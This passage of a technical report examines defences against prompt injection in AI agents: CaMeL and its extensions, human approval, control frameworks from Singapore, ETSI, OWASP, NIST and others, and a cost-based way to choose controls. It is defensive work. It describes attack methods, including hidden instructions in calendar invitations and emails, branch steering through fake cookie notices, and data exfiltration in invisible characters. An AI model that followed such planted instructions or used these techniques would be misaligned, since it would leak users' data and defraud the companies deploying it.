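5. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies the policy for sending messages. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses the call.

CaMeL uses both controls because separating the two models stops the agent from following the attacker's order, but only the label stops the message from going to the false address.

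The policy would also block the call if the channel contained no attack, because Bob's real address would come from the same channel and carry the same label. For the call to go through, the user would have to supply the address, or the company would have to treat some channels as trusted.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. When attacks were present, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356. The 30% figure may underestimate CaMeL's usefulness, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the test and had little reason to get the best results from it.

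Nikolaou and colleagues, whose system extends CaMeL, ran the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. On 22 of the tasks it failed, both CaMeL and the extension ran a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on these. On another 17, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a security policy, although there was no attack. A stronger model might find another way to do some of those tasks, but an address taken from an untrusted message would still be untrusted.

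The zero in the attack column comes from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so on its own it deserves the same caution as any other score on that benchmark. CaMeL's design is better evidence, because the privileged model can't follow instructions it never reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes this argument precise with a mathematical model of such systems, and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

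CaMeL's interpreter does not fully match that model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, acknowledges that the interpreter can miss a dependency when a program has branches. Suppose a program sets a payment to "approved" and changes it to "held" if an outside document mentions a dispute. If the document's author leaves the dispute out, the change never runs, and "approved" keeps its trusted label even though an outsider determined the result. The multi-agent extension has the same flaw, and the paper lists a fix as future work.

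An attacker can also exploit the branches without mislabelling anything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for everything that might appear. An average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. One branch deals with cookie notices, and when Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent could click on it and land on the attacker's site while still following its plan. They call this branch steering. Labels offer little protection here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

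CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole plan, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every route the plan could take and checks them before any tool runs. In one test, it rejected all seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what the extension adds but is little evidence of how often such plans occur.

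In 2026, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, so a company that wants either would probably have to build it. Such designs suit the support assistant less well than an assistant whose trusted user states the task in advance, because the support assistant's task comes from a stranger's email. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of CaMeL and also of Fides, a similar system that plans one action at a time. For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector instead. It would let a stranger trigger any action on the menu, so the company would have to make each one safe with narrow credentials and transaction limits.

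### Human approval

Software can hold an action until a person approves it, and an injection can't make the software skip that step. The person's decision is less dependable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They draw on older research, citing a 2017 study of privacy notices in phone apps for the point that people stop reading requests they find annoying. McKerchar likewise writes that people approve automatically when requests come too often. Neither source measures how often people approve harmful actions by AI agents, so approval fatigue is a well-founded concern, but its extent is uncertain.

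Reviewers would struggle to stay attentive if they had to approve every reply the support assistant sends. With 100 hostile messages a year and a 5% success rate, about five harmful actions would reach them. If they also had to approve the replies to all 50,000 genuine emails, they would make about 200 decisions every working day, and only about one in 10,000 would involve a harmful action. Suppose the company instead required approval only for large refunds and for emails to addresses not on file, and this came to 1,000 requests a year. Staff would then make about four decisions a day and could spend several minutes on each. Small refunds would go unchecked, but the transaction limits would contain the loss.

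The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise system designers or operators to decide when approval is necessary and never to delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the model could have it conclude that no approval was needed. The agencies recommend approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. McKerchar also recommends approval for changes to the agent's own tools and permissions. Without it, a single injection could give the attacker wider access in every later session.

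Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a reviewer learns very little from the name of a familiar service. Even a careful reviewer can miss something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe emails that carry stolen data in invisible characters, and a programming agent that adds a reference to a malicious package for the developer to install later. Emails are even harder to review through a voice assistant.

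A passkey, which confirms a person's identity with a fingerprint or face scan, can tie an approval to one specific request. McKerchar recommends this approach because a fooled agent can't imitate the approval or reuse an old one. It doesn't stop a reviewer who isn't paying attention from approving a harmful request. Approval also delays the work by seconds or minutes and requires someone to be available, so it doesn't suit systems that must react immediately.

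### A permitted action with the wrong content

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack that gets past almost all of these controls. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing John, and fixes both before it reads any outside data. An attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. These instructions can't add a third action or change the recipient, but they can change the body of the email. John might read that the afternoon's meeting with the auditors is cancelled, or that he should approve a request he would normally question.

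The assistant needs permission to read the calendar and write to John, so least privilege doesn't help. Other limits don't help either, because John is an approved recipient, the assistant sends only one email, and no code runs outside a sandbox. The log shows a normal task. CaMeL could label the email's body as untrusted, but a policy that refused untrusted text would also block the genuine schedule, which comes from the same calendar. A detector might flag the hidden instructions, but detectors make errors.

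If the assistant shows the draft to the user first, the user can catch the change only by knowing the day's schedule or checking the calendar. That check may be reasonable for a short email to a colleague. But an assistant that summarises 200 documents for a board meeting saves time only if nobody has to read them all to check the summary.

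## How existing frameworks divide required from recommended controls

Several organisations have sorted controls like these into required and recommended ones, but they don't all mean the same thing by "required". A control may be required by law, required for claiming to meet a standard, or required only in the sense that the writers think everyone ought to use it. To use one of these schemes, a team has to know which controls it makes compulsory, for whom, and on what basis.

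### Singapore's three levels

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates required from recommended controls most clearly. The Responsible AI team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed it to help large organisations govern many agents at once. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) explain how it works in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*.

An assessor starts with what the agent can do, such as search the internet, run code or make payments. Khoo and colleagues prefer this to writing rules for each product, because many products share the same capability and a single connector can provide many. A risk register then links each capability to risks, and each risk to controls. The register lists 46 risks, including baseline risks from parts that agents share, such as the model and its instructions. Each control has one of three levels.

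| Level | Name | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cardinal | Adopt the control as written, with no waivers |
| 1 | Standard | Adopt the control or adapt it sensibly |
| 2 | Best practice | Consider the control, especially for a high-risk system |

A cardinal control is as strict as a MUST in Bradner's sense. A standard control is stricter than a SHOULD, because a team with a good reason not to follow it still has to replace it with something else.

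When a company adopts GovTech's framework voluntarily, the cardinal controls are rules it imposes on itself. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to GovTech's for sample controls. This referral brings GovTech's framework more readers but doesn't make it law.

### Injection through a malicious website

GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* illustrates the levels with an agent that searches the internet and may come across a page containing hidden instructions. It recommends three controls:

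- **Structured search (cardinal).** The agent gets its results through a search interface that returns them in a defined format, instead of scraping whatever a page contains.
- **Input guardrails (cardinal).** A detector checks what the agent reads for prompt injection.
- **Trusted domains (standard).** The agent gives priority to results from verified, high-quality sites.

The paper by Khoo and colleagues has the same two cardinal controls, but its third is to filter web content before it enters the prompt.

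Structured search reduces how much hostile text reaches the model, but a search excerpt could still contain an attacker's sentence. The detector is probabilistic, and specialists disagree about whether detectors should be mandatory. Both cardinal controls also prescribe a method, which Bradner advised against doing unnecessarily. An agent that has to read whole articles may not be able to work from search results alone. Its team might prefer to have a quarantined model read the pages, but a cardinal control does not allow an equivalent.

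Neither cardinal control limits what the agent can do once an injection succeeds. The paper's draft register includes such limits but puts several of them at lower levels.

| Control in the draft register | Level |
|---|---|
| Put delimiters around untrusted input and tell the model to treat it as data | Cardinal |
| Limit access tokens to the minimum privileges | Cardinal |
| Run code that the agent writes in isolation, with network access blocked by default | Cardinal |
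| Give each agent only the permissions its tasks require | Standard |
| Let the agent propose transactions and have a separate controller execute them | Standard |
| Use a separate model to extract the needed fields from an input | Best practice |
| Keep personal and sensitive data from the agent unless strictly required | Best practice |

This order is hard to justify for an agent that strangers can write to. The framework classes delimiters as cardinal, even though a model may ignore them. Keeping customer records away from the agent is only a best practice, although it would prevent their theft whatever the model did. Khoo and colleagues call their list of controls tentative and acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so the levels are best read as expert judgement.

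The register also classifies human approval inconsistently. One entry lists confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" as a cardinal control, while another lists approval before "high-impact actions" as a standard control. A team can't tell from these entries whether it may adapt its approval step.

The shop with the support assistant would benefit from the flexibility of a standard control. The framework classes a refund as a business transaction, and a standard control requires the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. But the assistant's user is the customer requesting the refund, so a fraudster would confirm it. The shop could adapt the control by having a member of staff confirm large refunds instead.

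### When a cardinal control does not apply

The framework requires controls only for risks that an organisation considers relevant. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets a threshold for each score. A risk needs controls only if it reaches both thresholds.

Khoo and colleagues work through two invented agents. The first, Researcher, searches the web and writes reports. Its company sets the thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so the controls for that risk apply. Of the 38 risks that could affect Researcher, 10 are relevant, and these lead to 17 controls. The second agent, Vibe Coder, writes and deploys web applications. It has more capabilities, and its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3. As a result, 25 of the 48 risks that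 could affect it are relevant.

A cardinal control is therefore compulsory only if the organisation judges the risk relevant. If Researcher's company raised its impact threshold to 5, the website risk would fall below it and neither cardinal control would be required any longer, even though nobody had waived them.

The scoring can also become circular. Researcher's assessors give the use of an untrusted model a likelihood of 1 because the agent already uses verified models from trusted providers. The risk then counts as irrelevant, so the framework no longer triggers the cardinal control that requires trusted models. The assessors also give unsanitised input a likelihood of 1 because delimiters are already in place. If a developer later removed the delimiters, the score would be wrong, but the developer would not have broken any requirement from the assessment. A team can avoid this by scoring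 each risk as if its controls were absent.

A team that uses the register should keep a dated copy. The paper's summary of Researcher lists risks 53 and 54, but the register stops at 46. The summary also lists unsanitised input as relevant, while the detailed assessment lists it as not relevant. The summary's numbers probably come from an earlier edition of the register. GovTech's home page for the framework gives 7 August 2025 as its last update, several months before the paper came out in December.

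### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in that intelligence alliance published in May 2026, groups its "recommended best practices" by stage, from design to operation, and indicates whether each stage matters most to developers, vendors or operators. It does not rank the practices within a stage. Limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum appears in the same list as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. Most companies could start limiting privileges today, but they may need support from the vendor for the cryptographic proof.

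The conclusion describes human oversight, governance, accountability and monitoring as essential prerequisites. These subjects are too broad for a team to check whether it has done enough of each. The section on monitoring and auditing alone lists 14 practices, and the conclusion doesn't specify which are essential.

An appendix lists 18 more specific prerequisites for introducing agents. They include least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, threat modelling and regular tests of the incident response plan. Most are established security practices that apply to any software. The appendix doesn't mention human approval, even though the conclusion calls human oversight a prerequisite. The main text describes the whole list as prerequisites "to consider". An auditor couldn't use either list as a minimum standard.

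The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the support assistant, which can open every customer's record. The shop would have to narrow the assistant's access before considering detectors or logs.

The guidance is general advice with no legal force. It sets no single order of priority, which seems reasonable because the agencies are writing for government, critical infrastructure and ordinary industry at once. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. But this leaves each organisation to decide what to require.

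### "Shall" and "should" in a European standard

The European standards organisation ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations in its standards, including *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotations.

ETSI assigns its provisions to roles. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. A shop that built a support assistant around a purchased model and ran it on its own systems would be both a developer and a system operator.

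| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant the system only the permissions it needs to function, and assess their risk | |
| Logs | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches |
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Human oversight | Where oversight is meant to control a risk, build and maintain technical measures for it | Build in the ability for people to oversee the system |
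| Recovery | Adapt recovery plans to attacks on AI | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

A company could meet the logging requirement by recording everything, even if nobody reads the logs. The oversight rule is better designed. A team may decide not to use human approval, but if it relies on approval to reduce a risk, it has to make the approval step work.

Many of ETSI's "shall" provisions concern processes, such as training staff, keeping an inventory and assessing risk. ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. It also has a provision that works like a recorded exception, under which an operator that uses a poorly documented component must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place.

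The introduction to the ETSI document mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of the requirements do. The closest provision is that developers and operators shall ensure their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current agent could meet this if it meant resisting every injection. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls, so an auditor would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

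ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline did not bind companies, which would normally have to follow the standard only if a contract or a regulator required it. ETSI cites the EU AI Act only as background, so a company that meets the standard can't assume it has complied with the Act.

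### OWASP's verification levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of 191 requirements written to be testable. For example, one requirement is to verify that an agent's identity credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". AISVS is separate from AIVSS, OWASP's similarly named scoring system.

OWASP assigns each requirement one of three levels. Level 1 contains essential controls for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The support assistant answers customers and can read their records, so it belongs at Level 2 or above.

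GovTech's levels indicate how much freedom a team has to depart from a control, whereas OWASP's indicate which systems need it. The numbering also runs in opposite directions, since controls at GovTech's Level 2 are the easiest to leave out, while a system built to meet OWASP's Level 2 needs more controls than one built to meet Level 1. A company using both schemes would need to name the scheme whenever it mentioned a level.

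OWASP lets each organisation choose its own target, and says that AISVS is not a method for assessing risk. A requirement becomes binding when someone with authority adopts it, such as a security director who makes Level 2 company policy or a buyer who writes particular requirements into a contract. AISVS requirements are testable, so they suit contracts better than the broad recommendations in the Five Eyes guidance.

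In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The project says the standard extends its guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", which means applying controls while an agent is working. The announcement doesn't set out any rules or divide them into levels, so a team can't adopt requirements from it.

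### Rules for connecting tools

The Model Context Protocol specification uses MUST and SHOULD as Bradner defined them. Its rules bind developers who want to claim that their software conforms to it. Some rules are meant to let products from different companies work together, and others are for security.

In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, servers that provide tools MUST validate inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitise outputs. Client software, which connects an agent to those servers, SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before calling a tool, check results before passing them to the model, and log tool use. The controls that best protect against a malicious server are mostly recommendations, because a malicious publisher, like the one behind postmark-mcp, would ignore the requirements for servers.

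The protocol's rules on access tokens are stricter. A server MUST NOT accept a token issued for a different service, since otherwise a token stolen from one service could give access to another. GovTech's draft register also includes using only servers that check where tokens come from, but as a standard control that a team may adapt. However, authorisation as a whole is optional in the specification, so a server can conform without using tokens. A company that connects its agents to sensitive systems has to add its own rule requiring authorisation on every server.

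FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, is stricter about what reaches the model. At all four sensitivity levels in a development version of its control catalogue, untrusted input, including tool output, MUST be validated first. If validation detects an injection, the system MUST block or sanitise the input. This second rule covers only detected injections, so missing one would not violate it.

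### NIST's baselines and the missing agent overlays

The US government's approach starts from the harm that a failure could cause. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and its companion, SP 800-53B, groups them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A federal agency rates the harm it would suffer if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. The agency can then tailor the baseline if it documents its reasons.

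If a federal agency ran something like the support assistant and rated a loss of confidentiality as moderate but a loss of integrity or availability as low, the whole system would need the moderate baseline. The choice of baseline affects even basic controls. All three baselines include event logging, but only the moderate and high ones include least privilege, so an agent with far more access than it needs could pass under the low baseline. Federal agencies must use the baselines, while private companies may adopt them voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

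NIST wrote the baselines for information systems in general. To adapt them to AI, it is developing overlays, which add to or adjust a baseline for a particular type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, the project page had no draft for either. The only overlay material available there for download was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026.

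On the same day, NIST changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone looking for the overlays should search under both names. A team that needs to approve an agent now can use the general baselines but will have to work out how they apply to it.

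### What the law compels

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act lists attacks that providers should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an injected instruction could reasonably count as such an input.

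Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applications would normally qualify, so Article 15 would cover the hidden text in David C's CV example. A shop's support assistant normally would not qualify, even though it could leak every customer's record.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

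The shop still has legal duties in the meantime. If it handles personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Article 32 already requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Both laws require a result but leave the shop to choose the controls, such as a detector or staff approval of refunds, and to defend its choice afterwards.

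### Where the schemes agree and differ

The schemes mostly agree on limiting an agent's permissions and keeping logs, but they differ more on screening incoming text and on human approval. They agree partly because the documents draw on one another. ETSI's references include guidance from OWASP, the NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Five Eyes guidance refers readers to ETSI and OWASP. Five documents that recommend the same control are therefore weaker evidence than five independent tests of it.

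The table leaves out AISVS, which devotes whole chapters to access control, input validation and logging.

| Scheme | Who has to follow it | Limited permissions | Logging | Screening of incoming text | Human approval or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech Singapore | Organisations that adopt it | Cardinal for tokens, standard for agents' permissions | Cardinal | Cardinal for web search | Cardinal in one entry, standard in another |
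| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Nobody; it is advice | Recommended, and a prerequisite in the appendix | Recommended; the conclusion calls monitoring essential | Recommended | Recommended; the conclusion calls oversight essential |
| ETSI | Organisations that claim to meet the standard, or whose contracts or regulators require it | Shall | Shall keep logs, should analyse them | Shall check and sanitise inputs; no detector specified | Should make oversight possible |
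| Model Context Protocol | Developers who claim conformity | Servers MUST control access | Clients SHOULD log tool use | Servers MUST sanitise outputs, clients SHOULD check results | SHOULD |
| NIST baselines | US federal agencies | Moderate and high impact | All impact levels | Input validation at moderate and high impact | No general rule for agents' actions |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | Systems must record events automatically | Not specified | People must be able to oversee the system; approval of each action not required |

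## Deciding which controls to require

Existing schemes leave each team to work out which controls its own agent needs. A team that has listed the agent's attack paths can do this in five steps:

1. Name the outcomes that the organisation will not accept.
2. For each attack path to one of these outcomes, assume the model does what the attacker wants, and find the enforced controls that would still prevent the outcome.
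3. Require the cheapest set of controls that closes all of these paths. If no set does, remove a tool or do not deploy the agent.
4. For every other path, compare the loss a control would prevent with what the control costs.
5. Check that each control would work as a rule, and decide which agents the rule should cover.

Parts of this procedure come from published work. David C recommends the assumption in step 2. OpenAI advises teams to trace the path from untrusted content to a harmful effect, then identify an independent boundary that limits the effect. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies vetoes and mandatory controls before estimating expected loss, so a favourable estimate can't override them, but it demonstrates this framework mainly on invented data. The rule about the cheapest set and most of step 5 are inferences from this work, and the five steps have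 not been tested together.

### Naming the unacceptable outcomes

A team should describe each unacceptable outcome as an event, so that it can tell which attack paths lead there. "A data breach" is too vague, because it could mean one order number sent to the wrong person or the theft of every customer's record. The shop with the support assistant might name two events: an outsider collects customers' records in bulk, and the assistant sends phishing messages to people who never contacted the shop. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards.

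The list can't include every harm. If the shop accepted no risk of a stranger seeing one customer's order, it couldn't let its own staff answer email. Whoever would be accountable for the loss should approve the list, since the team that wants to launch the agent has a reason to leave harms out.

Expected loss doesn't show which outcomes could bankrupt a company, because it averages good years with bad ones. A 1% chance of losing $40 million has the same expected loss as a certain $400,000 bill, but the $40 million loss could bankrupt a company that can easily pay the bill. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how far a firm should deploy AI, uses expected loss and acknowledges that this understates the cost to a risk-averse firm.

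### Closing the paths to them

The shop assumes that any email can make the assistant do whatever its tools allow, so a detector doesn't count at this stage, however well it scores. The shop has two enforced limits to consider. One restricts each lookup to the customer who opened the ticket, and the other restricts replies to that customer's address on file.

The shop needs both limits. If it restricted only replies, an attacker could open an account, write in as a customer and have the assistant reply with other people's records. If it restricted only lookups, an attacker could pose as a courier and ask thousands of customers to forward a message to the shop. Hidden instructions in each forwarded message could make the assistant send that customer's record to the attacker. Together, the limits stop both attacks. They also prevent the phishing attack, because the assistant can no longer write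 to strangers.

Someone who took over a customer's mailbox could still obtain that customer's record. Suppose the $400,000 theft in the earlier estimate involved 2,000 records at $200 each, and one attack a year still succeeds under the new limits but exposes only one record.

| Control | Successful attacks a year | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
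| A detector that stops 90% of successful attacks | 0.1 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Limits on lookups and replies | 1 | $200 | $200 |

The detector makes thefts less frequent but doesn't reduce the amount stolen in each one, so the shop should still expect to lose $400,000 about once every ten years. If attackers learned to defeat the detector, thefts would become more frequent again. With the two limits, even 20 successful attacks in a year would cost the shop $4,000.

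The shop could instead have staff approve every reply. At two minutes for each of 50,000 genuine emails and $40 an hour, this would cost about $67,000 a year. The limits mainly add work for staff, who must handle the honest requests that the assistant no longer can. If these make up 1% of genuine emails and take ten minutes each, the added work costs about $3,300 a year, plus the cost of building the limits.

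Approval is also weaker protection when nothing else restricts the agent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated a reviewer who catches about 90% of harmful requests at first and fewer as requests pile up. These error rates were assumed rather than measured. An attacker who fully controlled the model got a severe action approved in every run by asking repeatedly. When software denied every request after the first in each run, a severe action was approved in 17% of runs. When software also limited the agent to the actions its task required, no severe action got through, partly because the researchers built those limits from the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge the results.

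Finding the cheapest set of controls is easy for a small agent. Four candidate controls allow 16 combinations, which a team can check by hand, but 30 allow more than a billion. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of language models in security planning, notes that an exhaustive search becomes impractical for large networks of attack paths. A team can reasonably start with controls that affect many paths. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each measure by how likely it is to work, how strongly the highest-scoring paths support it, and how often it appears across the paths. A high score doesn't guarantee that every unacceptable path is closed, so the team should add controls until every such path is closed. It should then try removing each control to see whether the others are enough.

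The team will have to estimate for itself most of the delay, lost usefulness and expense that controls cause. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 (19.6%) of the papers it examined reported security, delay, usefulness and cost together. Those figures came from different systems doing different work, so a team can't use them to rank controls by these drawbacks.

### When no control closes a path

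Suppose the shop also wants the assistant to answer repair firms that email to ask who bought a faulty product. The assistant would have to open many customers' records and send them to an outside address, which the two limits prevent. The shop could split the work by having the assistant pass the request to staff, who would start the search from an internal system. A separate tool that reads no outside text would then compile the list.

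Reducing the agent's authority may also be enough. Srivastava distinguishes four levels: recommending an action, carrying it out after approval, acting alone up to a cap, and acting alone without one. In one example, a refund agent designed to act alone is too risky for a live trial, so it is allowed to run only in "shadow mode", where nobody carries out its decisions. The company can then measure the agent's errors without losing money on them.

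If none of this works, the organisation should not deploy the agent. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion in its model when a breach would cause severe losses relative to the firm's readiness to handle AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. A shop that decided against the repair-firm feature might be able to publish a recall notice instead.

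Managers may want to go ahead anyway because the agent would save so much money. They are then treating the outcome as a large loss they are willing to risk, and the person who approved the list should either change it openly or refuse the deployment.

### Weighing the remaining paths

False refunds are not on the shop's list of unacceptable outcomes, so the shop can compare costs to decide whether to require staff approval. The assistant pays 3,000 refunds a year. If staff took two minutes to approve each one, the work would take 100 hours and cost $4,000 at $40 an hour. The expected loss from false refunds is only $2,000, so requiring approval would cost more than it saved even if staff caught every fraud. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing and insuring the losses that agents cause, likewise calls for human review only when the expected loss justifies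 the cost of the review.

The answer depends on the refund limit and the number of attempts.

| Situation | False refunds a year | Loss from each | Yearly loss at risk | Cost of approving every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 4 | $500 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| The shop raises the refund limit to $5,000 | 4 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Attackers make ten times as many attempts | 40 | $500 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

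With $20,000 at risk, approval is worthwhile as long as staff catch more than a fifth of the false refunds. If only the limit has changed, the shop can spend less by requiring staff approval only for refunds above $500. Attackers would then have to ask for $500 or less to avoid review, and the expected loss would fall back to around $2,000. This would not help against a tenfold increase in small claims.

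The starting estimate is also close to the point where the choice reverses. Approval would break even at 160 attempts a year instead of 80, or at a 10% success rate instead of 5%. The shop doesn't know either figure to within a factor of two, so it can decide against approval for now, but it should count the fraud it finds.

A larger volume of ordinary business can have the same effect. Srivastava describes an invented refund agent where 1% of requests are unsafe, each costs $200 if it gets through, and the company accepts an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 requests a day, the expected loss without controls is $219,000, so none are necessary. At 1,644 requests a day, the loss rises to about $1.2 million. The share of unsafe requests that the controls must stop is

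1 − (accepted loss ÷ loss without controls)

or 75% in this case. Staff who can review 600 requests a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see would stop only 31%. A trial at the lower volume would have given no sign that the larger system needed more.

The formula also works for the support assistant. If the shop's limit for losses from record theft were $10,000 a year, its controls would have to prevent at least 97.5% of the expected $400,000 loss, so a detector that stopped 90% would not be enough.

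A company that only maximised net savings could exceed its loss limit. In Srivastava's example, automated checks before payment were worth the most, about $2.0 million a year, but left an expected loss of $333,000. Srivastava modelled two changes that would bring the loss within the limit. Handling 1,400 requests a day instead of 1,644 reduced the expected loss to $284,000 and the value by about $300,000 a year. Keeping the full volume but adding a $100 refund cap reduced the expected loss to $167,000, assuming the cap halved the loss from each unsafe refund, and reduced the value by about $430,000 a year.

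### Four tests for a mandatory control

A control may be worth having and still make a poor rule. Before making it mandatory, a team should ask four questions.

**Can something outside the model enforce the control?** An instruction in the system prompt fails this test because the model may not follow it. An organisational rule can pass if, for example, the company's software refuses to issue credentials to an agent with no named owner.

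**Can someone check the control?** GovTech Singapore asks that controls be measurable, so that a team can easily confirm it has implemented them correctly. An assessor could test a lookup limit by requesting another customer's record and checking whether the database blocks the request.

**Is it specific?** GovTech wants each control to state who must do what, to what, and by when. This detail matters for designs like one described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in which a company checks a support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses the agent's stored permissions to call sensitive account functions, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A rule to "limit access to customer records" would not clearly forbid this design, but a rule that required a permission check at every lookup would.

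**Can every agent in scope meet the requirement?** If many can't, the list of exceptions will be long, and people may start to treat exceptions as routine.

The last three questions allow different methods. For example, the shop can require the database to block certain lookups without specifying which product to use.

| Proposed rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The assistant must treat emails as data | Fails, because only the model can carry it out |
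| The assistant must resist prompt injection | Fails, because no test can show that it resists every attack |
| The shop must protect customer data appropriately | Fails, because assessors could disagree about what it requires |
| Staff must approve every message from every agent | Fails, because the support assistant alone would need about $67,000 of staff time a year |
| The customer database must check every lookup and refuse any record except that of the ticket's customer | Passes for agents that work on one customer's ticket at a time |

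A control can pass these tests and still be unnecessary. GovTech asks authors to link each control to at least one risk in its register, which helps keep out rules that are easy to check but don't protect against a specific risk.

### Requirements that depend on access

The lookup rule makes no sense for an agent that summarises public news. A company with many agents can write such rules as conditional requirements, which apply only when an agent has a certain level of access or autonomy. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, requires supervision only for agents with all three of the risky properties it lists. OpenAI also recommends stronger controls as an agent's potential impact increases.

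A company might start with rules like these, which are an illustration drawn from the attack paths above and not from any published scheme:

| If an agent | It must have |
|---|---|
| Runs at all | A named owner, a log of its tool calls, and a tested way to stop it and revoke its credentials |
| Reads untrusted content and can open records about many people | Software that restricts each task to the records it concerns |
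| Reads untrusted content and can send data outside | Software that restricts the destinations |
| Can spend money | Limits in the payment system on each payment and on the daily total |
| Can take a severe action that nobody can undo | Approval for each such action, a cap on the number of requests, and enforced limits on what it may request |

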